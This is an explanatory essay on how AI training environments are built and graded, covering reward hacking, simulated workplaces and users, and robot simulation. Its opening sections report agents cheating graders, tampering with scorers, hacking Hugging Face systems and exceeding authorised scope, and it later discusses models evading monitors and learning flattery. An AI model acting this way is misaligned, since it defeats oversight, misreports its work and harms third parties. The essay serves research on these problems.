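The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said that a good environment must resist reward hacking. They described models that looked up a solution or found the fix in a later version of the code. One founder said that checking a task for such loopholes takes "many many iterations". Over the previous year, however, models had become less prone to exploiting them.

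A later evaluation suggests that the improvement was not steady. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

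| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. But if a grader had missed the cheating during training, it would have counted all of those attempts as successes. METR also cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate partly reflects the tests.

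In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the same title that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was that they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

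The agents had already found a general way to cheat at the exercises. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious, so they tried to make it look legitimate. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The evidence is limited because the agents' written reasoning may omit some of what influenced them, and the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Still, these agents cooperated for days to investigate the test itself, whereas reward hacking is usually described as a model stumbling on a weakness in a fixed test.

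METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This is a count of known cases, not a rate, so it can't show whether such behaviour is becoming more common per task.

### Authorised scope as part of the job

An employer who gives an agent access to the expense software hasn't given it permission to read colleagues' salaries, even if that would help it finish a report. Employers expect human workers to understand such limits, and a worker who ignored them would be bad at the job however good the reports were. An environment therefore also has to reward an agent for staying within the authority that comes with the task.

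Most of the graders described above can't detect when an agent does something it wasn't allowed to do. Reading a salary file doesn't change any record in the expense database, and breaking into another company's computers doesn't change how the answer to an exercise looks. The grader needs a log of what the agent did and a statement of what it was allowed to do. The statement is harder to supply because employers leave most limits unstated and rely on common sense.

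Failures of this kind can keep an otherwise capable system off the market. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Under Hubinger's criteria, this counts against performance competitiveness as well as alignment, because a model that its developer won't release can't fill any economic niche.

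### Whether graders are improving fast enough

More capable models make better judges. In a comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8%. Models also help find faults in graders, and OpenAI observed after its second audit that such flaws had recently become easier to detect.

Models are getting better at writing rubrics too. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts compared automatically written rubrics with expert ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which. A majority favoured the expert rubric for only five questions. But an analyst reading a rubric judges whether it covers the right points, not whether a model could learn, over thousands of attempts, to satisfy it with poor answers.

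Mahmoud and colleagues also tested stronger judges under that pressure. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the panel unanimously rejected 15–21% of newly credited medical criteria and 19–28% of science criteria, with no upward trend. These rates are much lower than with the weaker judge, but GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run.

They then asked the three panel models to compare the medical model's answers before and after training. The panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

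This is probably because 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. It is fairly easy to list the facts an answer should include, but an answer can mislead in too many ways to list. Gunjal and colleagues had already met this difficulty. When they removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score didn't change. A more accurate judge can't fix the omission, because it would still be applying the same incomplete list.

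The experiment is limited because its rubric-free judges were also language models, its main model was small, and each setup had only one training run. The results are more favourable where people did the judging, as clinicians did in *ResidencyRL*. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that machine-learning experts preferred a rubric-trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of assessments. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), evaluators compared a new rubric-trained research agent with an earlier one on 30 pairs of reports. The new agent won 12, tied 10 and lost 8, which could easily be chance.

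Rubric training can produce work that experts prefer, but it can also make work worse while raising its scores. The *ResidencyRL* reward subtracted points for dangerous behaviour and excessive length, which may explain some of its success, but the two medical studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model does not always train against the same list.

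Developers can also monitor attempts for cheating and give no reward when they find it. In the expense example, a monitor that caught just one shortcut in 20 would lower the shortcut's pass rate from 63% to 59.85%, slightly below that of honest work. But training would then favour shortcuts that are harder to detect. METR similarly worries that future models might appear better behaved because they have learned to evade monitoring. It regards OpenAI's decision not to train against its models' written reasoning as a good sign, because such training would encourage the models to conceal their intentions. A developer may therefore do better to keep its most revealing check out of the reward and use it only to find out what training has produced.

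## Simulated software and workplaces

The grader in the expense-report example could compare the database with a correct record only because the developer controlled the database. On a live expense system, the eight attempts would have produced eight real claims, six of them wrong, and the company might have paid some of them. Nobody could then restore the system to exactly its earlier state, so the next attempt would start from a different one. Training algorithms that compare attempts at the same task need every attempt to start from the same state.

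Public websites, which need no login, are also poor places to train agents. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft project on training agents to use computers, point out that a training run repeats each task thousands of times, while website owners redesign pages and slow down or block automated visitors. Developers also can't see a website's database, so a second model has to judge from screenshots whether the agent succeeded. These models tend to accept an agent's confident claim that it completed an action, even when nothing happened.

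Developers build copies of real software and workplaces, which they can break, reset and run in parallel. What a model learns in a copy is useful only if it also works in the original.

### From copied websites to fictional companies

The simplest environments copy a single application. Turing, a company that builds training environments, has made DashDoor, modelled on a delivery app, and DeskZen, a helpdesk where an agent works through support tickets and passes difficult ones on. Turing explains in *Structure the next generation of model reasoning* that each of its environments is a self-contained package with commands for fetching a task, resetting the application and scoring the result.

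Most office jobs involve using several applications and working with other people. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) describes TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 175 tasks in which agents browse the web, write code and message simulated co-workers. When TheAgentCompany appeared in 2024, the best agents completed 24% of the tasks.

Companies now simulate workplaces in far more detail. Turing created Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer whose invented employees have salaries and personal lives. Such workplaces contain financial records, performance reviews, disputes and office gossip, according to the radio station WOWO's summary of a report in The Atlantic. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants help write the scenarios. One is a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate.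 Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that investors have also backed a San Francisco start-up to build simulated jobs.

The gossip and irrelevant paperwork are there so that the model has to work out which files matter. A lawyer with 100 documents has to do this, and may find that an internal email contradicts an official record, but a model given a folder of six receipts does not. An environment can reward this skill only if it contains irrelevant or misleading material.

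Invented companies also reflect their creators' ideas of normal work. Staff at Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, and WOWO mentions a concern that AI systems could learn such habits. Whether they do probably depends on the grader, since training won't discourage an agent from scheduling work at midnight if those schedules still score well.

### How Echoverse builds, repairs and grades an application

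Echoverse contains ten simulated applications, including email, banking, medical billing and holiday rentals. It also has two collections of web pages that each give practice with one kind of control. Pandya and colleagues argue that the number of environments matters less than their depth. They call an environment deep when its interface supports every workflow its tasks require, from start to finish, and each workflow changes the stored data in a way that is precise enough to check.

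How deep a simulation needs to be depends on its tasks. A simulated bank needs no mortgage page if no task involves a mortgage, but a rental site where users can't set the number of guests is shallow even if it has many pages. Permissions and error messages must follow the real product's logic, and data must stay consistent between users, so that cancelling a meeting removes it from both calendars. Early choices should also limit later options.

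People first write a few example scenarios. AI agents expand these into a specification and then into a list of claims that software can check. One claim might be that changing the number of guests on a booking changes the number in the database. Agents write the application only after making this list. Other agents test each claim by using the interface and reading the database, and others repair whatever fails. An application moves to the next stage when at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains.

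Agents then write tasks about items that exist in the database and check that each task is possible. They have access to the application's source code as well as its screens, which helps them tell an impossible task from a difficult one. People supervise the whole process.

Repairs continue once models start attempting the tasks, because a failed attempt may be due to a fault in the software. In EchoStay, the rental site, a faulty guest-count control prevented correct bookings from registering. With the control fixed, 78% of the affected bookings could be completed, up from 48%. In the messaging application, the grader no longer matched the data, and repairing this raised the share of gradable tasks from 34% to 99%. Pandya and colleagues forbid repairs that make a task require less, since these would raise pass rates without improving anything.

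Temporary faults can also distort training. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that taught a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the drawing software timed out, the grader gave a score of zero, as though the painting were bad. The developer fixed this by leaving those attempts out of the comparison.

Every attempt in Echoverse begins with a fresh copy of the database. Suppose the task is to book a particular flat for two guests and report the total price. The AI agent that wrote the task has already queried the database to find the correct change and price. When the attempt ends, software lists every difference between the original database and the new one. A language model checks whether the list includes the required booking and whether the reported price matches, accepting $288 for $287.62. The score is the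 lower of the two results, so a correct booking with the wrong price fails.

The judge doesn't receive the screenshots or the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't pass by claiming to have made a booking. But the judge's instructions also tell it to ignore changes beyond the required ones. This is sensible when an agent stars an email while marking it as read, but taken literally, the rule would also pass an agent that makes the required booking and cancels somebody else's. The instructions for checking answers also accept extra information alongside the correct answer, so an agent that can't determine which of two prices is right might pass by reporting both.

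Developers can check for unwanted changes if they specify what the agent should leave alone. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, for example, documents a tool that checks an agent's side effects as well as the final state of the data.

### What training in Echoverse achieved

Most of the Echoverse results come from imitation. A model with 9 billion parameters learned to copy 21,009 attempts at the tasks by GPT-5.4, a much larger model, after the graders had discarded the failures. The small model's average success rate over fourteen test sets rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. Ten of the test sets used the applications in which the small model had trained. The other four tested date pickers and search filters, half of them in unfamiliar designs.

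The same model improved much less on two benchmarks that use live websites. Its success rate rose from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web. These figures come from runs through a browser service that avoids some of the blocks on automated visitors.

Pandya and colleagues had expected a modest gain, because both benchmarks mostly involve looking things up on public sites, while Echoverse concentrates on changing records behind a login. The difference between the simulated and live results therefore reflects the different tasks as well as the simulation gap. The result was somewhat clearer when the simulated and real sites matched more closely. When the researchers added their copy of a code-hosting site to an earlier, smaller training mix, success on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%.

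To test the importance of depth, they trained two versions of the small model for the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI site Hugging Face. One version learned from attempts in shallow copies and the other from attempts in deep copies. Both then took tests on the real sites:

| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 48% |
| Shallow copies | 75% | 48% |
| Deep copies | 85% | 65% |

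Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) claims that a shallow environment can be worse than no training. In a blog post on the project, the company goes further and concludes that high fidelity is "a must-have" and that shallow environments hurt the agent. The evidence is too weak for these broader conclusions, partly because each site had only a few dozen test tasks. Five percentage points on Allrecipes is about two tasks, and the 17-point gain on Hugging Face is about six tasks out of 37. The shallow copies also came with short, self-contained tasks and the deep copies with longer ones, so practice at longer tasks may explain some of the difference.

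Repairing EchoStay appeared to have a larger effect. A model trained on the first version of the site succeeded on 16.2% of its tasks, while a model trained on the repaired version succeeded on 38.5%. But each model was tested on the version it was trained on, and the two versions had different tasks, so part of the increase could come from the change in the test. Testing both models on the repaired site would have been a fairer comparison.

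Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning only after the imitation stage. They reasoned that a model that copies successful attempts gets few examples of noticing and undoing a mistake, and that GPT-5.4's mistakes would differ from the small model's. They trained the small model on 353 distinct tasks in five of the applications. They chose tasks it had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, so that the algorithm would probably have both successes and failures to compare.

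The reward had two parts. The database check scored the whole attempt, and a model that judged screenshots gave a point for each step that had a useful effect, so detours earned less. The model brought back some of the unreliability that the database check was meant to avoid, so the researchers left its points out of the final test.

In that test, the score rose from 58.8% to 68.0% on 125 tasks that the model had not practised, 25 from each application. The gain is equivalent to 11 or 12 tasks and comes from a single training run. With 125 tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points, though using the same tasks before and after training makes the difference between them somewhat more certain. The researchers measured the gain only in the simulated applications, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improved work on real ones.

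A model trained on an accurate copy of one website may learn habits that fail on others. Pandya and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a small model on six kinds of date picker and a wide range of search filters, spread over 300 differently designed pages. Robotics researchers vary their simulators for the same reason. The model's success rate on ten unfamiliar kinds of date picker rose from 34.0% to 57.3%. But GPT-5.4 scored 94.7% on the same test, so the small model had learned only part of the general skill.

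### How small errors add up

Suppose a copy behaves differently from the real application with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of what happened before. The probability that an attempt of n steps meets at least one departure is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 5% for 50 steps, the limit for each attempt during Echoverse's reinforcement learning, and 39% for 500 steps. Many jobs that take a person several days would need more than 500 steps.

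If a task is scored only once, as a pass or fail at the end, a policy's pass rates in the copy and in the real application can differ only because of attempts that reach a step where the copy behaves differently. The gap is therefore at most 5 percentage points for 50-step tasks and 39 points for 500-step tasks.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the simulation lemma in their work on efficient reinforcement learning. It covers the more general case in which rewards can come at any step. Their version limits the error in each transition probability separately. A common modern version compares two environments with the same states, actions and starting state. Each episode lasts H steps, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

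Suppose that, for every state and action, the expected rewards in the two environments differ by at most ε_r. Suppose also that the probabilities they assign to any set of next states differ by at most ε_p. Then, for every policy π:

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ Hε_r + ε_p × H(H − 1)/2

Here J is the undiscounted expected return. The first term adds up the possible reward errors over H steps, and the second adds up the effects of reaching the wrong state. An error in the transition after step h can affect only the H − h remaining rewards, so it changes the return by at most ε_p(H − h). Summing this over all steps gives ε_p × H(H − 1)/2.

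If the rewards are exact and ε_p is 0.001, the simulated and real returns can differ by up to 1.2 out of a maximum of 50 when H is 50, and by up to 125 out of 500 when H is 500. Making an episode ten times as long therefore raises the limit about a hundredfold. The policy that is best in the simulation could fall short of the best real policy by up to twice these amounts, because the simulation might overestimate the return of one and underestimate the return of the other.

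These are worst cases. A price that is wrong by a penny will rarely change the outcome of a booking, and an agent that checks its work can recover from many departures.

However, the lemma requires the error to be small for every state and action, including those that ordinary users never reach. A developer who replays thousands of normal sessions might find an error rate of 0.001 and still miss a rare sequence of clicks that wrongly produces a refund. If that sequence earns reward, training will make it more common, just as it taught the hide-and-seek agents to surf on boxes. The trained agent would then encounter such errors much more often than the users whose sessions the developer replayed.

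Software faults also tend to occur together. The broken guest-count control affected every booking that depended on it, rather than one step in a thousand at random. This kind of fault is easier to find and repair than a scattered one, but until someone repairs it, it consistently trains the wrong behaviour.

Real software has faults, such as slow pages and buttons that sometimes do nothing. A simulated copy without these faults leaves out part of the job. Pandya and colleagues note that nobody can repair a live website during a task, so the agent has to notice when an action had no effect and try another. Designers could let agents practise this by adding faults to the copy, as long as there is still another way to reach the goal.

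### When a language model plays the software

AI agents wrote the Echoverse applications, but each finished application is an ordinary program with a database. A developer can avoid writing an application by having a language model generate every response while the agent acts. Given a description of a rental site, for example, the model makes up a page of results when the agent searches for flats, and the details of a flat when the agent clicks on it.

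An environment simulated by a language model is quick to make, so it could cover rare software that nobody would pay to copy. It can also respond to actions that a programmer wouldn't have anticipated. Keeping its responses consistent is much harder. If the agent books a flat at step 5, that flat should be unavailable at step 40, and the simulating model has to work this out from a long transcript instead of looking it up in a table. A model that responded correctly 99% of the time would make at least one error in almost 40% of 50-step attempts.

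Grading is difficult too, because no separate database records what happened. The grader has only the transcript, which may be inconsistent. A trained agent might also learn to influence the model that simulates the software. If the agent states that a manager has approved a refund, the model may continue as though this were true, whereas a real program would check the approval record.

Keeping the facts in an ordinary database and using a model only for language avoids most of these problems. For example, the database records whether a flat is free, and the model writes the host's reply.

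### What tidy tasks leave out

Even realistic software gives agents little practice at real work if the instructions are too precise. Turing built Calendar Gym to test how well agents schedule meetings when they can see only part of other people's calendars. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists access permissions, reasoning about time and coordination among the environment's challenges. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% when the same tasks used natural descriptions.

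A precise task might ask the agent to add an event to calendar 4471 at 14:00 on 6 May. An employee would be more likely to ask the agent to put the budget review in the finance team's calendar once Dana is back. The agent has to find the right calendar, work out which Dana the employee means, and look up when she returns. If agents still complete 90% of tasks once they have these details, their overall rate of 40% implies they get the details right about 44% of the time.

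Training only on the precise tasks would miss most of this difficulty. It would also teach the model little more about scheduling, because in most groups of attempts nearly all would succeed. In this case, an author can easily fix the problem by rewriting the request in natural language and keeping the same software and grader, since the correct calendar hasn't changed.

Some requests remain ambiguous after the agent has searched everything it can see. For example, if a request mentions the finance team and the company has two, a competent assistant asks which one the user means. Training an agent to do this requires somebody to answer its questions.

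### Simulated customers, colleagues and negotiators

Developers usually have a language model play the user, following private instructions. The instructions might describe a customer who wants to exchange a pair of shoes, has a budget of £60, and has her order number in an email. The environment then checks whether the agent changed the order correctly. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests customer-service agents this way.

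Simulated users behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators on τ-bench. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions.

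Both studies are about testing agents, and the consequences for training may differ. An easier simulated customer isn't necessarily worse for training, because if every approach becomes easier by the same amount, the best one still scores highest. Training suffers when the simulator changes which approach scores highest.

Suppose an agent can either act on a customer's first message or first check what the customer wants. Simulated customers explain themselves clearly, so acting at once succeeds 90% of the time. Checking first succeeds 85% of the time, because longer conversations leave more room for mistakes. Real customers leave things out, so acting at once succeeds with only 55% of them, while checking first succeeds with 75%. Training with the simulator would favour acting at once, which would make the agent's success rate with real customers 20 percentage points lower than if it checked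 first.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also found that rule-based rewards were "orthogonal to human-perceived quality", meaning that the automatic score was a poor guide to how good people thought the service was. This is a serious limitation of grading from the database, which works well for expense claims and bookings. A customer may get the right exchange and still find the conversation so tiresome that she shops elsewhere. Adding a simulated customer's rating to the reward wouldn't help much if simulated customers rate nearly everything highly.

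Developers can instruct a simulator to be curt, forgetful or angry. The simulated patient in *ResidencyRL*, for example, named her blood pressure drug only if the agent asked. But developers need records of real conversations to know how common such behaviour is and what provokes it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* introduces the User-Sim Index, which measures how closely a simulator resembles real users and could help developers choose between simulators.

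Simulated customers that behave like real people in ordinary conversations may not do so once the agent starts trying unusual tactics during training. Software faults can go unnoticed in normal sessions for the same reason. If flattery makes simulated customers accept a refusal, the agent will probably learn to flatter, however well the simulator scored beforehand.

Colleagues and negotiators are harder to simulate than customers because they have their own interests and remember how people have treated them. If a simulated supplier always lowers its price after the third demand, the agent will learn to make three demands. A real supplier might agree once and then charge more next year, or give scarce stock to a more pleasant client. Even a perfectly realistic conversation would not teach restraint if the episode ended when the two sides agreed on a price. The episode would have to continue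 through later deals, which would give errors more time to accumulate.

Developers could also let the opponent learn, as the teams did in hide-and-seek, so that it would stop giving in to the third demand. But two AI negotiators that train together may develop signals and conventions that no human supplier would understand. This is less of a problem in Go, where the rules alone decide who wins, than in negotiation, where success depends partly on what real people consider fair.

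## Physical work and motor control

Whether physical work is easier to simulate than office work depends on what the robot touches. Physicists have known the laws that govern a falling cup for centuries, whereas nobody can write down rules that predict how a supplier will react to a third demand. Simulators predict the movement of a robot's own limbs well, but they are much less reliable once its fingers close on an object.

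The last of Hubinger's four test cases was fine motor control. He first asked whether people need it from advanced AI, and they do if they want AI to cook or assemble furniture. Hubinger expected training a system to imitate human language to be competitive for decision-making and other highly cognitive tasks, but not for fine motor control. A written description of threading a needle leaves out most of the forces involved, so a robot has to learn them from practice or from people who steer it.

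### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every rigid part in a scene. At each step, usually a few thousandths of a second, it adds up the forces on each part, including gravity and the pull of the motors, and updates the motion:

new velocity = old velocity + time step × force ÷ mass

new position = old position + time step × new velocity

Similar equations handle rotation. They are accurate for an arm moving through empty air if someone has measured the arm. When two parts touch, the simulator must also calculate the force that stops them passing through each other and the friction that resists sliding. Real surfaces meet at microscopic bumps that no simulator represents, so developers use approximations. For example, MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, lets objects overlap slightly under pressure.

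A small error in a simulator's friction coefficient can make a grasp that works in simulation fail in reality. Suppose a gripper holds a half-kilogram jar, which weighs 4.9 newtons, between two fingers. Each finger can support at most the friction coefficient times the squeezing force. If the coefficient is 0.5 in the simulator, a squeeze of 5 newtons can support 2 × 0.5 × 5 = 5 newtons, and the jar stays up. If the real coefficient is 0.4, the same squeeze can support only 4 newtons, and the jar falls.

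In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues ran into the limits of simulation when they trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn a block to a requested orientation. Their simulated motors turned the joints directly, while the real hand pulls on tendons, and their simulated contacts were rigid, although real surfaces deform. They wrote that such effects are "difficult or impossible" to model in a rigid-body simulator. Cloth is even harder to simulate because it can bend anywhere, whereas six numbers are enough to describe a block's position and orientation.

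Touch was also hard to simulate. Each fingertip contained a small balloon of fluid with a pressure sensor, whose reading depended on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact as well as on force. The simulator could determine whether a finger was touching the block, but not what the sensor would read. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore left out the touch sensors and relied on external cameras and a motion-capture system. These were enough for turning a block in full view, but they wouldn't be enough for tasks hidden from the cameras, such as finding a key in a pocket.

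### Training in many simulations at once

Domain randomisation accepts that no single simulation will match reality. Developers train the robot in a wide range of simulations instead, so that the real world looks like one more variation. Andrychowicz and colleagues first adjusted their simulator to match measurements of the real hand. At the start of each episode, the software then multiplied its physical properties by random factors, including these:

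| Property | Range of the factor |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Mass of the object and hand parts | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping in the joints | 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Strength of the motor response | 0.75 to 1.5 |

While the hand moved, the software also added noise to the observations, delayed actions, and pushed the block with small random forces to stand in for effects missing from the simulator. A separate neural network learned to locate the block from three camera images. It trained only on artificial scenes with random lighting, textures and camera positions.

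In the jar example, this range of factors would give friction coefficients from 0.35 to 0.65. A fixed squeeze would have to be at least 7 newtons to hold the jar in every variation. If the jar were a full paper cup that collapsed at 6 newtons, no fixed squeeze would always work, and the robot would have to judge from its first movements how slippery the cup was. This is why Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy a memory. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the memory's contents correctly predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

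The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block's orientation and its target. The hand also received 5 points for reaching the target and lost 20 for dropping the block. A simulator can compute this reward easily because it stores the block's exact orientation.

In ten trials on the real hand, the policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row, out of a maximum of 50. A policy trained without randomisation reached a median of 0. The median in simulation was 50, so randomisation reduced the gap between simulated and real performance but did not eliminate it. Randomisation also raised the practice needed to learn the task from about 3 simulated years to about 100.

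Choosing the ranges over which to vary a simulation's properties took a lot of manual tuning. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Training starts in one simulation based on measurements of the real hand. The algorithm repeatedly sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly, so training gets harder as the policy improves.

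They compared this method with hand-chosen ranges on the block task, using the same amount of training time. The hand-tuned policy did slightly better in simulation, averaging 42.5 successes to the automatic method's 40.5, but on the real hand it averaged only 2.7 to the automatic method's 13.3. A developer who chose between them by simulated score would have chosen the policy that did worse on the real hand. When the researchers reran the 2018 policy, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, presumably because they had since modified both the hand and the simulation.

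The robot hand's Rubik's cube policy used about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Ordinary software worked out the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. A full scramble required 43 successful turns and flips. In ten trials using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, the best policy completed at least half the sequence six times and all of it twice. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

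### Why walking is easier than handling

Walking transfers from simulation more easily. Andrychowicz and colleagues noted in 2018 that other researchers had used randomisation to transfer walking to relatively simple robots. Developers now commonly train legged robots in simulation and run the learned controllers on real machines without further training.

A walking robot normally touches its surroundings only with its feet, and its designers can measure its mass and the properties of its motors in advance. The robot can often correct a badly placed foot with the next step, and many different gaits are acceptable. The reward can be as simple as distance covered without falling. A robot hand, by contrast, must handle objects of unknown weight and texture, its points of contact change constantly, and one slip can end the attempt.

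Handling has improved since the Rubik's cube work. *Visual Dexterity* (2022) trained a single controller in simulation to turn hundreds of different objects and used it directly on a real hand. The first reward counted an attempt as successful when the object was close to the requested orientation. The hand tended to rock the object back and forth around the target, so the researchers added penalties for moving the fingers and the object. The reward had to specify that the hand should stop when the job is done, which a person would take for granted.

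### Practice on real robots

Practice on a real robot avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but it can't run faster than real time, and someone has to reset the task after each attempt, for example by unfolding a shirt. Training this way became more practical once robots could start with some skill. They now usually start with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The model first learns by imitating recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

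In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning on real robots to improve such a model, which had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts each, spread over four robots and without human corrections. Box assembly took 600 unaided attempts per round, plus 360 in which an expert could take over. If every attempt lasted the ten minutes allowed in the tests, the two rounds of box assembly would take 320 robot-hours, excluding the time to reset the scene.

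People judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The reward subtracted 1 for every time step and a large amount for failure, so faster successes scored higher. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. If it predicts 500 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 400, the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectation, so its actions over those 50 steps have an advantage of +50. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 600, the advantage is −150.

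The developers labelled each action positive or negative by whether its advantage exceeded a threshold, then trained the model to reproduce both kinds, with the label as an input. At test time they gave it the positive label, which made it choose the better kind of action. This method uses failed attempts, which plain imitation would have to discard.

Amin and colleagues used reinforcement learning on real attempts to more than double the number of espressos and varied laundry items a robot completed per hour, and to roughly halve its failures. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, which they tested with button-up shirts. In another test, the starting model often failed to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time.

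Physical Intelligence also reports that the robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These are the developer's own demonstrations, and the robot's ten minutes for one box is probably much longer than a factory worker would need.

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, needed far less practice because it left the large model unchanged and trained only a small network to adjust that model's movements. The small network receives a compressed summary of the large model's internal processing, along with the movement the large model proposes. It learns to change that movement when doing so makes success more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the proposal. It also chooses ten time steps of movement at once, because inserting a plug can take up to 1,000 steps, and with one decision per step the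 algorithm couldn't reliably identify which decisions had affected the outcome.

The robot practised only the hardest few seconds of each task, such as getting a screwdriver into the head of a tiny screw. Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, after 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. Success on the hardest part of the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. With Ethernet plugs, half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had learned to press the plug and wiggle it slightly, which nobody had shown it and which worked better than backing off and trying again.

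These results are good evidence that an environment can incentivise fine motor control when people can see whether an attempt worked. But people remained part of the environment, judging success, resetting the scene, correcting mistakes and, in the second project, deciding during training when the small network should take over. Xu and colleagues needed about 40 minutes of experiment to get their first five minutes of useful Ethernet data.

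### Practice inside a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action, so nobody has to measure friction or write equations for cloth. The robot's policy can practise inside these predictions. It receives a predicted image, chooses an action and receives the next predicted image. Another network judges whether the task succeeded.

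*WoVR+* (2026) describes a test on six real tasks, including precise insertion and handling soft objects with two arms. The policy first imitated 100 demonstrations per task. The researchers then recorded 120 real attempts at each task and used them to train the world model and the networks that judged success. After 50 training updates inside the world model, with no new real data, the robot succeeded in 67 of 120 test attempts, up from 47. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a larger gain across four real tasks, where training with a world model's feedback raised the average success rate from 43.4% to 75.1%.

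A predicted video can look convincing but show the wrong result of the robot's actions. *RISE* (2026) observes that most such models prioritise visual plausibility over control. For example, if a gripper closes just to the left of a cup, the model may still show the cup rising, because that is what usually happened in the recordings. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested tended to make tasks easier than they were in reality. A policy trained in such a model could earn rewards for careless grasps.

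*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared the results of training the same starting policies with two world models, one adapted to follow actions more closely and one trained on expert demonstrations. On four real tasks, success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with the first model than with the second. With the second, success rates at packing boxes and collecting pens stayed the same or fell. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so a 12-point difference amounts to only three trials, but the first model gave better results on all four tasks.

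In *World-Gymnast* (2026), training in a learned world model beat training in a hand-built simulator on every real task except closing a drawer, even though the simulator included digital copies of the test scenes. But the starting policy rarely completed any of the other tasks in the simulator, so it had few successes to learn from. The result is therefore weak evidence about which kind of simulation is more realistic.

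### Combining simulated and real practice

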